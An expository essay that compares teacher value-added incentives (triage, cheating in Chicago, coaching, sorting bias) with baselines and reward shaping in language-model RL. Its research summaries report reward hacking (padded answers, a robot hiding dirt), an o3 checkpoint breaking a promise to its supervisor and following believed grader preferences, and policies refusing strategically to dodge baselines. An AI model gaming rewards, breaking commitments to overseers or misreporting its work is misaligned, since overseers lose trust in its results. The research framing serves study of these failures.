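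Pay for percentile is meant to give teachers a reason to help every pupil. Uganda is a difficult place to test this, because officials judge schools by results in the primary leaving exam, and some teachers encourage weak pupils to drop out before they can fail it. *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that offered pay for percentile to sixth-grade mathematics teachers in half of 302 rural schools. The bonuses covered one year and averaged about two months' salary for a new teacher.

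Nearly two years after the start, 60% of the pupils were still attending the same school, compared with 56% in the control group. Test scores did not rise overall. In schools with mathematics textbooks, pupils who started in the top half improved by 0.19 standard deviations on the harder questions, but weaker pupils did not improve. Teachers reported more effort whether or not their school had books. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps most when pupils have a book they can use, and a sixth-grade book is little use to a child who has not mastered second-grade arithmetic. So teachers may not be able to help all pupils progress equally, even when pay for percentile gives them the same reward for each pupil's progress.

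### Does ranking discourage teachers from helping each other?

Teachers seem to learn from their colleagues. In 2009 the economists Kirabo Jackson and Elias Bruegmann reported that pupils in North Carolina made more progress when their teacher's colleagues were more effective, especially if the teacher was inexperienced. If a pay scheme discouraged teachers from helping each other, pupils could lose more than they gained from the extra effort it encouraged.

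The risk depends on who the rivals are. Suppose a school has five teachers and pays each of them $20 for every point by which their pupils' average gain beats that of the other four classes. A teacher who helps a colleague's class gain four more points raises the others' average by one point and loses $20. The weight on the colleague's result is −1/4, as in GRPO with five responses. In a contest among 1,000 teachers, the same help would cost only 8 cents, but it would still earn the teacher nothing. Larger groups likewise move GRPO's weight toward zero, not toward +1.

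For this reason, Barlevy and Neal advise against contests between teachers in the same school. They suggest a district could rank whole schools or grades instead, so that colleagues share the reward for helping one another.

The three experiments largely avoided the problem. In China, only 11 schools had more than one sixth-grade mathematics teacher, and the researchers told those teachers that they would not compete with each other. In Uganda, each school had one such teacher, and the schools were at least two kilometres apart so that rivals were unlikely to know each other. In Tanzania, teachers competed with others across the country. The results therefore do not show what would happen if close colleagues competed.

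The economists Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul studied fruit pickers on a British farm who worked alongside their rivals. They found that output rose when the farm stopped basing pay on how pickers performed relative to one another and instead paid them for the amount they picked. Loyalka and colleagues interpret this to mean that pickers had been holding back because working faster would have reduced their co-workers' pay. Teachers who like their colleagues might hold back for the same reason.

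The policy normally writes each response in a GRPO group without access to the others, so responses cannot help each other or hold back out of loyalty, and they affect one another only through the reward formula. They also all come from the same policy, which keeps any improvement regardless of which response led to it, whereas a teacher who helps a colleague may see only the colleague rewarded. A developer can recalculate a group's rewards with one response removed, but a school cannot observe how a teacher's colleagues would have done without that teacher's help, so it has no equally direct way to pay for it.

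## Raising the measured gain without real improvement

A measured gain is only as trustworthy as the scores used to calculate it, whichever baseline a developer or district chooses. A reward model can overrate a response, just as a test can overstate what a pupil knows. Subtracting a baseline removes some of these errors, but not the ones that reward hacking exploits.

### Shared and specific errors

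One can split a measured reward into three parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + a(x) + e(x, y)

Here q is the response's true quality, a is an error shared by all responses to the prompt, and e is an error specific to this response. To make the split exact, let a(x) be the average error over the reference policy's responses, so that e averages zero over them. Subtracting the baseline then gives

gain = [ q(x, y) − reference policy's average quality ] + e(x, y)

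The part in brackets is the real improvement. The shared error cancels, including the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores, but the specific error remains in full. This specific error averages zero before training. Training makes responses with high measured gains more common, whether the gains come from quality or from error, so the average error tends to rise.

Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every 100 words, and the reference policy gives one of two answers to a prompt.

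| | Concise answer (100 words) | Padded answer (500 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 80% | 20% |
| True quality | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Error from length | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Arbitrary constant for this prompt | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Measured reward | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Measured gain (baseline 5.8) | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Real gain (average quality 1.9) | +0.1 | −0.4 |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the padded answer 83% of the time. Its average measured gain is 0.95, but its true quality falls by 0.32. Raw rewards lead to the same policy. An accurate reward model would reduce the padded answer's share from 20% to 8%.

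A developer who knew about this bias could compare each answer only with reference answers of the same length. That would remove the error, but the measured gain would also leave out any real benefit of a longer answer.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot that earns reward for every square that looks clean to a sensor. The robot can either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. A hand-written policy that hid the dirt scored 24.0 and disposed of none, while one that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 of the four pieces on average. Subtracting the same baseline from both scores would still leave the hiding policy ahead. Penalising the tricks stopped a trained robot from hiding dirt, but Osei had to know what the tricks were.

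Finding unknown errors in a reward takes new information. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) treat the true reward as the flawed reward plus a correction, which they learn from preferences. They compare how a policy trained on the flawed reward behaves with how a reference policy behaves. Where a preference contradicts the flawed reward, their method mostly lowers the reward for the less preferred behaviour. On benchmarks known for reward hacking, it matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The preferences were simulated, so the tests do not show how well the method works with human judges. Comparing the two policies' behaviour reveals errors in the reward that subtracting the reference policy's average score cannot.

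### Passing the gain through a sigmoid

Another approach leaves the errors in place but limits how much a policy can earn from them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference As Reward, or PAR:

reward = average of σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ) over reference responses y_ref

This is the reward model's estimate of the chance that annotators would prefer the response to one from the reference policy. It rises from 0.5 when the two scores are equal to 0.98 when the response leads by four points, and any further lead adds less than 0.02.

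Fu and colleagues give two reasons for bounding the reward. The first is that high scores are unreliable. In their tests, the reward model's predicted preferences matched an outside judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8 (a lead of 1.4 points) and less well above that. The second is that PPO's critic has trouble learning to predict very large rewards, and its errors then cause overly aggressive updates.

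They support the second reason with a theorem that limits the variance of the summed rewards to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, the limit is a million, so the theorem guarantees very little. A simpler and more useful fact is that a final reward between 0 and 1 can never have a variance above 0.25.

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, trained with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model agreed with the recorded preferences about 70% of the time. The table shows results after one pass through the data, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The win rates are against the starting model and adjusted for length.

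| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Raw reward, standardised with running mean and spread | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Raw reward, clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Reward model with length separated out (ODIN) | 0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
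| Log-sigmoid of the gain | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Raw reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policy trained on raw rewards showed typical signs of reward hacking, as its measured reward kept rising while its win rate fell. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one such policy produced a meaningless string of technical words. Another, when asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, described Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices. ODIN produced the longest answers, although it should have removed the incentive to write long ones.

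Simple rescaling came close to PAR, although it uses neither a sigmoid nor a baseline for each prompt. Most of the benefit over raw rewards may therefore come from keeping rewards small. The sigmoid's advantage was clearer when Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, as the win rates for rescaling and WARM declined while PAR's held up. The baseline also mattered, since a sigmoid of the raw score did much worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference response.

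A limit on rewards does not by itself keep the policy near its starting point. The KL penalty was so weak (β = 0.005) that, at the optimum, an advantage of just 0.1 would multiply a response's odds by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. PAR probably helps by making training slower and steadier on the way to that optimum. This fits the finding that PAR delays hacking and makes it easier to stop training in time, but does little to improve the best policy found during training.

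Further tests used Anthropic's helpfulness data and four base models. With PPO and raw rewards, the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B fell to zero, while PAR kept training stable. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw rewards and ended near 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B, raw rewards did slightly better than PAR, with a win rate of 84% against 81%. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of responses and agreed with the automated judge about 75% of the time.

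### Do models learn to please the grader?

A policy can find overrated responses by trial and error, as in these experiments, or by working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult software tests may be hacking its reward without having any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes good behaviour is rewarded.

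Scores alone rarely distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that wants to do what its developers intend, because graders usually reward the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, an automated grader favoured one coding style and users favoured another. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The grader gap is how much more often the model uses a style when it believes the grader favours it than when it believes users do. The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows users.

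The team applied this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow during training. Comparisons that did not involve the grader, such as between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. So the gap probably didn't grow only because later versions absorbed the documents better.

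In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found it could not complete its task without the tool. This time the documents put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
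| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any documents. Documents that led it to believe the grader wanted honesty were enough to change this, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task completed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a second test, in which a model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

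Training a model to cheat on tests also increased its reward-seeking. After such training, the average grader gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A version of the model Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly changed much less.

The evidence is limited because the beliefs were false and artificially planted, and the researchers could not rule out that some documents were more persuasive than others. The trend also varied between tests, and the results do not show how o3 behaves after safety training. Still, they make it plausible that reinforcement learning can teach a model to look for specific errors in its reward, and a baseline does not prevent this. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, stray text described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the late version answered 4.

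### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Some teachers raise scores by changing their pupils' wrong answers to right ones. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for this in Chicago's records of every test answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classes whose scores rose unusually sharply one year, then rose only a little or fell the next. They also searched for suspicious patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of correct answers, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

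Either sign can appear by chance. Jacob and Levitt therefore counted the classes with both and subtracted the number they would expect if nobody cheated. They concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year, or about 200 classes. They tested their method by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class. It detected just over half of the clumsy alterations and over a third of the careful ones. When they instead simulated equally large gains from good teaching, it flagged fewer than 3% of classes.

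Teachers cheated more when they had more to gain from it. From 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and made some pupils repeat a grade if they scored below a minimum. Cheating then rose in low-scoring classes but not in those with average or better scores. In a class one standard deviation below average, probation raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points, and the rule on repeating a grade raised it by about 0.65. The overall rate of cheating was 1.1%. Teachers were also less likely to cheat in classes with more pupils whose scores did not count.

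Among the tenth of classes with the largest reading gains, those that had probably cheated had lost most of their extra gain a year later, while those with ordinary answer patterns kept 81% of theirs. Jacob and Levitt (2003) report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that when the city later retested more than 100 classes, scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, but honest classes with large gains kept them.

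Under value-added scoring, a falsely raised score also raises the next teacher's target. If the district's model carries 70% of any difference into the next prediction, ten false points mean that the next teacher has to make up seven points that the pupil never learned. A school whose teachers share a bonus would have to cheat again to offset the higher targets.

### Coaching for the test

A teacher can also stay within the rules and teach pupils to do well on one particular test. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a two-year programme in rural Kenya that offered prizes to teachers in 50 randomly chosen schools, with 50 others for comparison. Some prizes went to schools with high average scores and others to schools that had improved most since 1996. A prize was worth between 21% and 43% of a teacher's monthly salary.

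Scores rose on the government exams that determined the prizes. On separate exams with no prizes attached, the gains were small and not statistically significant. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions where they had to write in the answer, which suggests they had learned exam technique. Teachers were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time, and set no more homework, but their schools held more exam preparation sessions. The gains on the prize formula disappeared after the programme ended.

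Teachers can also coach pupils for American tests. In a 1988 study that Corcoran describes, 86% of pupils correctly added decimals set out vertically, as on the state test, but only 46% could do the same sums set out horizontally. On New York's 2009 mathematics test for eighth grade, half the points came from seven of the state's 48 standards. Corcoran also compared Houston teachers' value-added on two reading tests that the same pupils took at about the same time of year. More than 17% of the teachers in the top fifth on the state test were in the bottom two-fifths on the other. Coaching may explain some of this, but so may noise and differences in what the tests cover.

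If every teacher coaches equally, the value-added model counts the extra points as normal progress, so nobody's rating rises. Ratings still rise for teachers who coach more than the others, and fall for those who refuse to coach.

### Missing pupils and low starting scores

When a school's rating depends on its average score, the quickest way to raise that average may be to keep weak pupils from taking the test. Macartney cites the economists Cullen and Reback for an example of schools exempting disadvantaged pupils from it in response to such incentives.

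The Kenyan programme guarded against this by counting every pupil enrolled at the start and giving absent pupils very low marks, 15 on multiple-choice exams where guessing would earn about 25. It also left out pupils who enrolled later, so that schools could not gain by recruiting strong ones. The dropout rate did not change, but Glewwe and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the improvement on the prize formula came from more pupils taking the exams.

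Value-added ratings leave out more pupils than average scores do, because each pupil also needs a score from the previous year. Corcoran found that 86% of Houston pupils in grades four to six had a current reading score in a typical year, but only 66% also had one from the previous year. Only 47% of pupils learning English as a second language and 41% of recent immigrants had both scores. Many pupils lacked a score for innocent reasons, such as a move from another district, but their teachers still had no reward for helping them.

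The previous year's score can also be too low, which makes the gain look larger. In most districts a teacher can't easily arrange this, because that score is also the result of another teacher, who wants it to be high. Lowering the baseline is much easier when the same teacher gives one test in autumn and another in spring, because the teacher can skip preparation for the first test, allow less time for it or mark it harshly. Kenyan schools could not lower their baseline, because the prizes for improvement used scores from two years before the programme began.

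The three pupils from the running example, with predicted scores of 95, 50 and 5, illustrate how value-added scoring affects each method. If all three score as predicted, their average score is 50 and their teacher's value-added is zero. The table shows how much each method would add.

| Action | Average score | Value-added |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the middle pupil's answers, or coaching, to add 6 points | +2 | +2 |
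| The same coaching by every teacher in the district | +2 | 0 |
| Excusing the weakest pupil from the test | +22.5 | 0 |
| Excusing the middle pupil, if that pupil would have scored 6 points below the prediction | +2 | +2 |
| Lowering the middle pupil's previous score by 10 points | 0 | +2.3 |

Value-added scoring therefore removes the reward for excluding pupils just because they are weak, but it adds a reward for lowering the starting score. It rewards altering answers as much as before. It also gives teachers a reason to cheat for pupils of every ability, whereas under Chicago's pass marks cheating was most useful for weak pupils.

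### Choosing favourable cases

Besides excluding a pupil who would fall short of the prediction, anyone who can choose which cases count can raise the measured gain by picking those whose baseline is too low. Suppose a pupil who usually scores 60 was ill for last year's test and scored 45. If the model carries 70% of that drop into this year's prediction, the prediction is 10.5 points too low. A teacher who knows about the illness will want this pupil, and a principal can favour a teacher by assigning them several such pupils.

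The same selection would work with prompts. Suppose a policy is identical to the reference policy and succeeds 50% of the time on every prompt, and the developer has estimated each baseline from four responses. If the policy could restrict itself to the prompts with baselines of 0.25 or less, almost a third of them, its average measured gain would be 0.30 even though it is no better than the reference policy.

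In standard training it has no such choice. The program draws the prompts and scores every response, including refusals. A policy gets a choice if refusals go unscored, or if a developer gives them a gain of zero on the grounds that they are neither good nor bad. On each prompt,

average gain = chance of answering × ( success rate when answering − b(x) )

The policy can now avoid having the baseline subtracted by refusing, so it does best to refuse whenever its success rate is below b(x). It learns to refuse the easy prompt if it would be right 90% of the time and the reference policy 95%, and to answer the hard prompt if it would be right 6% of the time and the reference policy 5%.

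The remedy is to give refusals a fixed raw reward and subtract the baseline from that reward as well. If the raw reward is 0.3, the policy should answer whenever its success rate is above 30%, whatever the baseline.

A model could also choose its tasks if it works as an agent that picks them from a list, or if it writes its own practice problems. It could then exploit errors in the baselines without seeing the baselines themselves. Suppose a developer measured the reference policy with a length limit that cut off many of its proofs, then removed the limit for training. The baselines for proof tasks would be too low, and a model rewarded for its average gain could learn to choose proofs because they had earned high rewards before. Random errors in individual baselines would be harder to exploit, because the model would have to see the same prompts repeatedly and remember which ones earned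 high rewards.

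## Whether the gain can be credited to the teacher or the model

A gain can mislead even when nobody cheats, coaches or picks favourable cases. Pupils may score higher than predicted because their parents hired tutors, not because of the teacher. Or the teacher may have caused the gain, but the test measures little of what the district wants children to learn. Critics of value-added ratings have raised both objections, and researchers know more about what causes the gains than about how valuable they are.

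### How sorting can distort a rating

Schools rarely assign pupils to teachers at random. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, lists some of the things that matter: the school's view of a pupil's ability and personality, requests from parents, teachers' specialities, and accidents such as the date a child enrols. A value-added model has no direct data on most of these. He splits a teacher's average gain in a given year into four parts:

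average gain = teacher's effect + lasting sorting bias + one-year sorting bias + noise

Suppose a principal gives hyperactive children to the same patient teacher every year, and these children progress two points less than expected from their earlier scores. If they make up half the class, the teacher's rating is one point too low every year. Averaging over ten years removes most of the noise and the bias that affects only single years, but the rating is still one point too low.

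### Can a fifth-grade teacher change fourth-grade scores?

Rothstein's earlier paper, *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), tested for sorting by using three common value-added models to estimate fifth-grade teachers' "effects" on their pupils' fourth-grade gains in North Carolina. A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, yet the estimated effects were large.

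Pupils' earlier progress must therefore be related to which teacher they got, but the ratings may still be right. Suppose a school puts the pupils with the highest fourth-grade scores in one fifth-grade class. Those pupils will tend to have gained more than average in fourth grade, so their fifth-grade teacher will appear to have affected their progress before teaching them. But the standard model predicts fifth-grade results from fourth-grade scores, so it already allows for this advantage. If the school used no other information to assign pupils, the teacher's rating can still be unbiased.

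Koedel and colleagues describe several studies that criticised the test. One showed that it can reject an unbiased model, and another showed that it works poorly in small samples. A third found that part of Rothstein's result came from sorting that did not persist from year to year. In correspondence, Rothstein himself called his findings "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias.

### Shuffling the classes

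An experiment can settle the question more directly. In 2008 Kane and Staiger rated teachers in Los Angeles in the usual way, then had classes randomly assigned within pairs of teachers and checked whether the ratings predicted the pupils' results. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, run by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, repeated this on a larger scale and reported its findings in 2013. The table shows how much of each predicted difference between teachers appeared in their pupils' scores.

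| Experiment | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Measures of Effective Teaching | 1.04 | 0.70 |

If the figure is 0.85, two classes whose teachers' ratings predicted a ten-point gap would end up 8.5 points apart. This 15% shortfall is called forecast bias.

None of the four figures differs significantly from 1, but their standard errors are about 0.2 or higher, so the reading result of 0.70 is compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 1.1. The later project's predictions also used other measures of teaching alongside value-added. Both experiments shuffled classes only between teachers in the same school, and only where the principal agreed, so they provide little evidence about sorting between schools.

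Even a perfect experiment would not isolate what happens in the classroom. If parents respond to a weak teacher by helping more at home, the measured effect includes their help.

### Following teachers who move

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) tested for bias in two ways, using school and tax records for more than a million children in New York City.

The tax records contained family details that value-added models normally lack, such as household income, home ownership, retirement savings and the mother's age when the child was born. Leaving these out biased the ratings by only about 0.2%. Earlier test scores and the other standard controls already reflected much of the families' advantage, and the rest was almost uncorrelated with teachers' value-added. But principals do not see tax returns when they assign children to classes, and Rothstein objects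 that these family details are mostly permanent, whereas sorting may depend on recent changes in a child's life.

The other test used staff changes. Suppose a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves a school in 1995. If the ratings are right, that year's fourth-graders should score lower than the previous year's by the amount the ratings predict. Chetty and colleagues compared whole grades rather than classes, because a parent who gets a child into the better of two classes does not change the grade's average. They also calculated each rating without data from the two years they were comparing, so that luck in those years' scores could not affect both the prediction and the result.

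Scores changed by 0.957 points for every point of predicted change, with a standard error of 0.034. The forecast bias was therefore about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger repeated the study in Los Angeles and also reported unbiased forecasts in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, even for teachers who moved to schools with very different average scores.

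### Rothstein's replication and the reply

Rothstein then applied the same method to North Carolina and got 1.030, close to the New York result. But the method assumes that pupils do not change when teachers do. A school in an area that is becoming richer might attract better teachers and better-prepared children at the same time. So he checked whether changes in teachers' ratings also went with changes in the pupils' scores from the year before, which they should not do if the assumption held. For every point of predicted change, the earlier scores rose by 0.144 points.

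When he measured pupils' gains instead of their final scores, the main figure fell to 0.889. It stayed at or below 0.93 in every version that adjusted for pupils' preparation.

Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing teachers. Someone who taught for only a year or two may have no rating from other years. Chetty and colleagues had left out these teachers and their classes, which removed 16% of the teacher observations in New York. The method depends on including every child in the grade, because if a class is left out, the sorting between classes can affect the average again. When Rothstein put the missing classes back with estimated ratings for their teachers, his preferred figure came to about 0.85.

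Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) disputed both steps in a reply also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*. They argued that last year's scores are a poor check because those scores also help determine the ratings. In the simplest case, a good teacher moves from fourth to fifth grade with the same pupils, so the pupils' fourth-grade scores and their fifth-grade teacher's rating are both high. When Chetty and colleagues dropped teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the suspicious figure in New York fell from 0.171 to 0.052, which is not statistically significant. The main estimate of forecast bias did not change significantly.

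Chetty and colleagues also objected to Rothstein's use of estimated ratings for missing teachers. Teachers in the same grade of a school tend to be alike, so giving a missing teacher an average rating introduces an error that pushes the result below 1. In schools with no missing teachers, estimates from New York, North Carolina and Los Angeles showed no sign of forecast bias. Rothstein considers those estimates imprecise. Their standard errors were about four percentage points instead of two, but Chetty and colleagues say they are still precise enough to rule out his figures.

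The reply seems to explain most of the link with earlier scores, since the link nearly disappears when the teachers who cause the overlap are excluded. But it does not explain Rothstein's finding that, in North Carolina, changes in ratings also went with changes in pupils' race and eligibility for free lunches, which no earlier teacher can affect. Chetty and colleagues answer that adjusting for these changes lowers the estimate by only 3.5 percentage points, and that they found no such pattern with parents' income in New York.

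### Accurate on average, but not for everyone

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Chetty and colleagues calculate that the competing estimates imply that 86.0%, 93.3% or 95.7% of the differences in teachers' ratings reflect real effects on achievement. A district estimating how much pupils would gain if it kept its highest-rated teachers would make similar plans with any of these figures.

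An individual teacher faces a different risk, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Let V be the variance of teachers' true effects, B the variance of their lasting sorting biases, and C the covariance between the two. The share of a predicted difference that turns out to be real is then

share = (V + C) / (V + B + 2C)

If the biases are unrelated to true effects, C is zero, and a share of 0.85 means B is about 18% of V. In the invented district from the section on noise, where true value-added has a standard deviation of 2 points, the lasting bias would have a standard deviation of about 0.84 points.

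But schools may give difficult children to the teachers who handle them best. The best teachers' ratings would then be too low, and C would be negative. One study that Rothstein cites estimated the correlation in North Carolina at −0.3. With that correlation, a share of 0.85 implies that B is 32% of V. Even a share of 1, which means no forecast bias, would leave B at 9% of V.

Rothstein calculates what this could mean for teachers rated in the lowest tenth. With a share of 0.85 and no noise in the ratings, more than a quarter of them would not belong there. With a correlation of −0.3, more than a third would not. With no correlation but realistic noise in three-year averages, nearly half would not.

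Chetty and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out. They designed their study to measure forecast bias, and they say the bias in individual ratings could be even larger than Rothstein suggests. They want researchers to measure that bias directly instead of inferring it from assumptions about C, and the exchange ended without agreement.

### Do teachers make children taller?

*Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) used value-added models to estimate each teacher's "effect" on pupils' height instead of their test scores. Teachers cannot plausibly change how tall their pupils are. The data covered more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-graders in New York, where schools measure height every year as part of a fitness check.

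Among fourth-graders, having a teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add 0.22 standard deviations to a child's height, or about 0.65 inches. The corresponding figures were 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for English. Comparing teachers only within the same school reduced the height effects to 0.16 or 0.17. The height effects were also larger than those the researchers got by shuffling pupils among teachers at random, so the luck of which children landed in which class could not fully explain them.

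Sorting does not seem to explain teachers' apparent effects on height. More than 60% of the schools appeared to group pupils by earlier achievement, but the researchers found little sign of grouping by height. A teacher's effect on height in one year was also almost uncorrelated with the same teacher's effect on height the next year, and with the teacher's effect on test scores.

That leaves things that affect a whole class for one year. For example, whoever measures the children might let one class keep their shoes on. Averaging over 25 pupils doesn't remove an error they all share, and a model with only one year of data includes it in the teacher's estimated effect. Models that compare several years can separate lasting effects from one-year effects. When Bitler and colleagues used such models, the effects on height disappeared.

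The result is a serious warning about annual ratings, which many districts use. It does not undermine Chetty and colleagues' results in the same way, because they used a multi-year model. In Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?*, the researchers object to claims that their study discredits all value-added models. They also point out that the better models respond slowly when a teacher improves, which limits their use for annual bonuses.

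The study also does not rule out bias in value-added models. Schools sort children by achievement much more than by height, so a model could pass the height test and still give teachers credit for the pupils they were assigned.

### What is a higher score worth?

Even if a teacher does raise test scores, parents and taxpayers mostly care about how pupils do later. In a second paper in 2014, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff followed their New York pupils into adulthood. Rothstein reproduces the paper's main figures. One year with a teacher one standard deviation better was associated with a rise of 0.82 percentage points in the share of pupils in college at age 20, and with $350 more in annual earnings at 28. Chetty and colleagues calculated that replacing a teacher in the lowest 5% with an average one would raise pupils' lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom in present value, or $10,000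 per pupil in a class of 25.

These estimates need stronger assumptions than the ones for test scores, because family background affects adult earnings in ways that earlier test scores may not capture. Controlling for parents' details from tax records lowered the college figure to 0.71 points and the earnings figure to $286. The staff-change method avoids some of these problems and gave a similar result for college attendance, 0.86 points. It was too imprecise to be of much use for earnings, so the earnings claim rests mainly on the weaker method.

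Rothstein had no data on adults in North Carolina, so he used high-school records. With the staff-change method, he estimated that a better teacher raised the share of pupils planning to go to college by 0.61 percentage points, or 0.41 after adjusting for earlier scores. The adjusted figure has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.88. Rothstein stresses that this interval includes zero, but it also includes the New York estimate, so the North Carolina data are weak evidence either way. Chetty and colleagues also reject the adjustment, for the same reason they reject earlier scores as a check.

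### Different tests, different teachers

A good teacher should be rated well whichever reasonable test of the subject students take. *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models* (Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues, 2023) reports mixed evidence on this. A 2011 study by John Papay found that switching tests changed teachers' ratings far more than switching statistical models did. If the district had based pay on the ratings, a different test would have changed the average teacher's pay by $2,178. A 2018 study by Backes and colleagues found that ratings remained fairly stable when a new test replaced the old one.

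Other measures of good teaching overlap only weakly with value-added ratings. Polikoff and Porter expected a correlation above 0.30 between these ratings and how closely a teacher's lessons matched the content of the test, but hardly any of the correlations they found were that large. Principals consider more than test results when they judge a teacher's quality.

Value-added scores based on tests miss some effects of teaching that may matter more than test gains. In 2018 the economist Kirabo Jackson reported that ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina affected absences, suspensions and course grades as well as test scores. Teachers' effects on behaviour were only weakly correlated with their effects on test scores, and they better predicted whether pupils finished high school. A district that rewards only test gains may overlook teachers who keep children in school.

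### What the professional bodies and the review concluded

The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that value-added models usually measure correlation, not causation, and that most studies attribute 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. That range is compatible with the effects described above, though people often quote it as proof that teachers hardly matter. If a teacher one standard deviation above average raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, teachers account for 0.2², or 4%, of the variation. A better teacher can therefore make a noticeable difference to a class even though most differences between pupils have other causes.

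In 2015 the American Educational Research Association set out eight technical requirements for using value-added scores. It asked for several years of data and a published margin of error, and said that districts should never use the scores alone.

Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues reviewed 75 articles published through 2018 in leading education and economics journals. They rated the evidence in each from 1 (challenges the use of value-added to evaluate teachers) to 5 (supports it).

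| Type of evidence | Average rating | Weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 2.08 | 2.68 |
| Precision and stability | 1.59 | 2.12 |
| Bias | 2.21 | 2.75 |
| Links with other measures and later outcomes | 2.65 | 3.42 |
| Consequences of using the ratings | 2.23 | 2.91 |

The weighted ratings are higher because supportive papers, especially those by Chetty and colleagues, are cited more often. Sixteen articles found evidence of bias, and eight found evidence against it.

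These averages are easy to overinterpret. The reviewers recorded how each article presented its evidence but chose not to judge its quality, so an opinion piece could count as much as a study of a million children. The review is best read as a survey of expert opinion, which it found lukewarm and divided. It also covers only the use of value-added to rate individual teachers, which a researcher could oppose while accepting that value-added measures real effects on average.

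### When developers can observe the baseline

Most of the argument about sorting exists because nobody can observe how the same class would have done with a different teacher. A developer can make the equivalent comparison by running the reference policy on the same prompt that the trained policy answered. With a pass/fail reward, 100 responses estimate the reference policy's success rate on that prompt with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The comparison also avoids the problem that parents might hire a tutor under one teacher and not another. If the two policies work under the same conditions, the difference in their average scores is the effect of replacing one with the other on those prompts.

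This credits the gain to the trained policy as a whole. To credit it to one part of the training, such as a change to the reward, the developer needs a second training run that differs only in that part.

There are three situations in which developers face something closer to the schools' problem.

*Feedback from real users* is one such case, because people choose which model to use and what to ask it, and they tend to save hard requests for the model they trust most. In this invented log, the new model is better at every kind of request but looks worse overall because it gets more of the hard ones.

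| | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 80% | 85% |
| Success on hard requests | 40% | 45% |
| Share of requests that are hard | 20% | 70% |
| Overall success | 72% | 57% |

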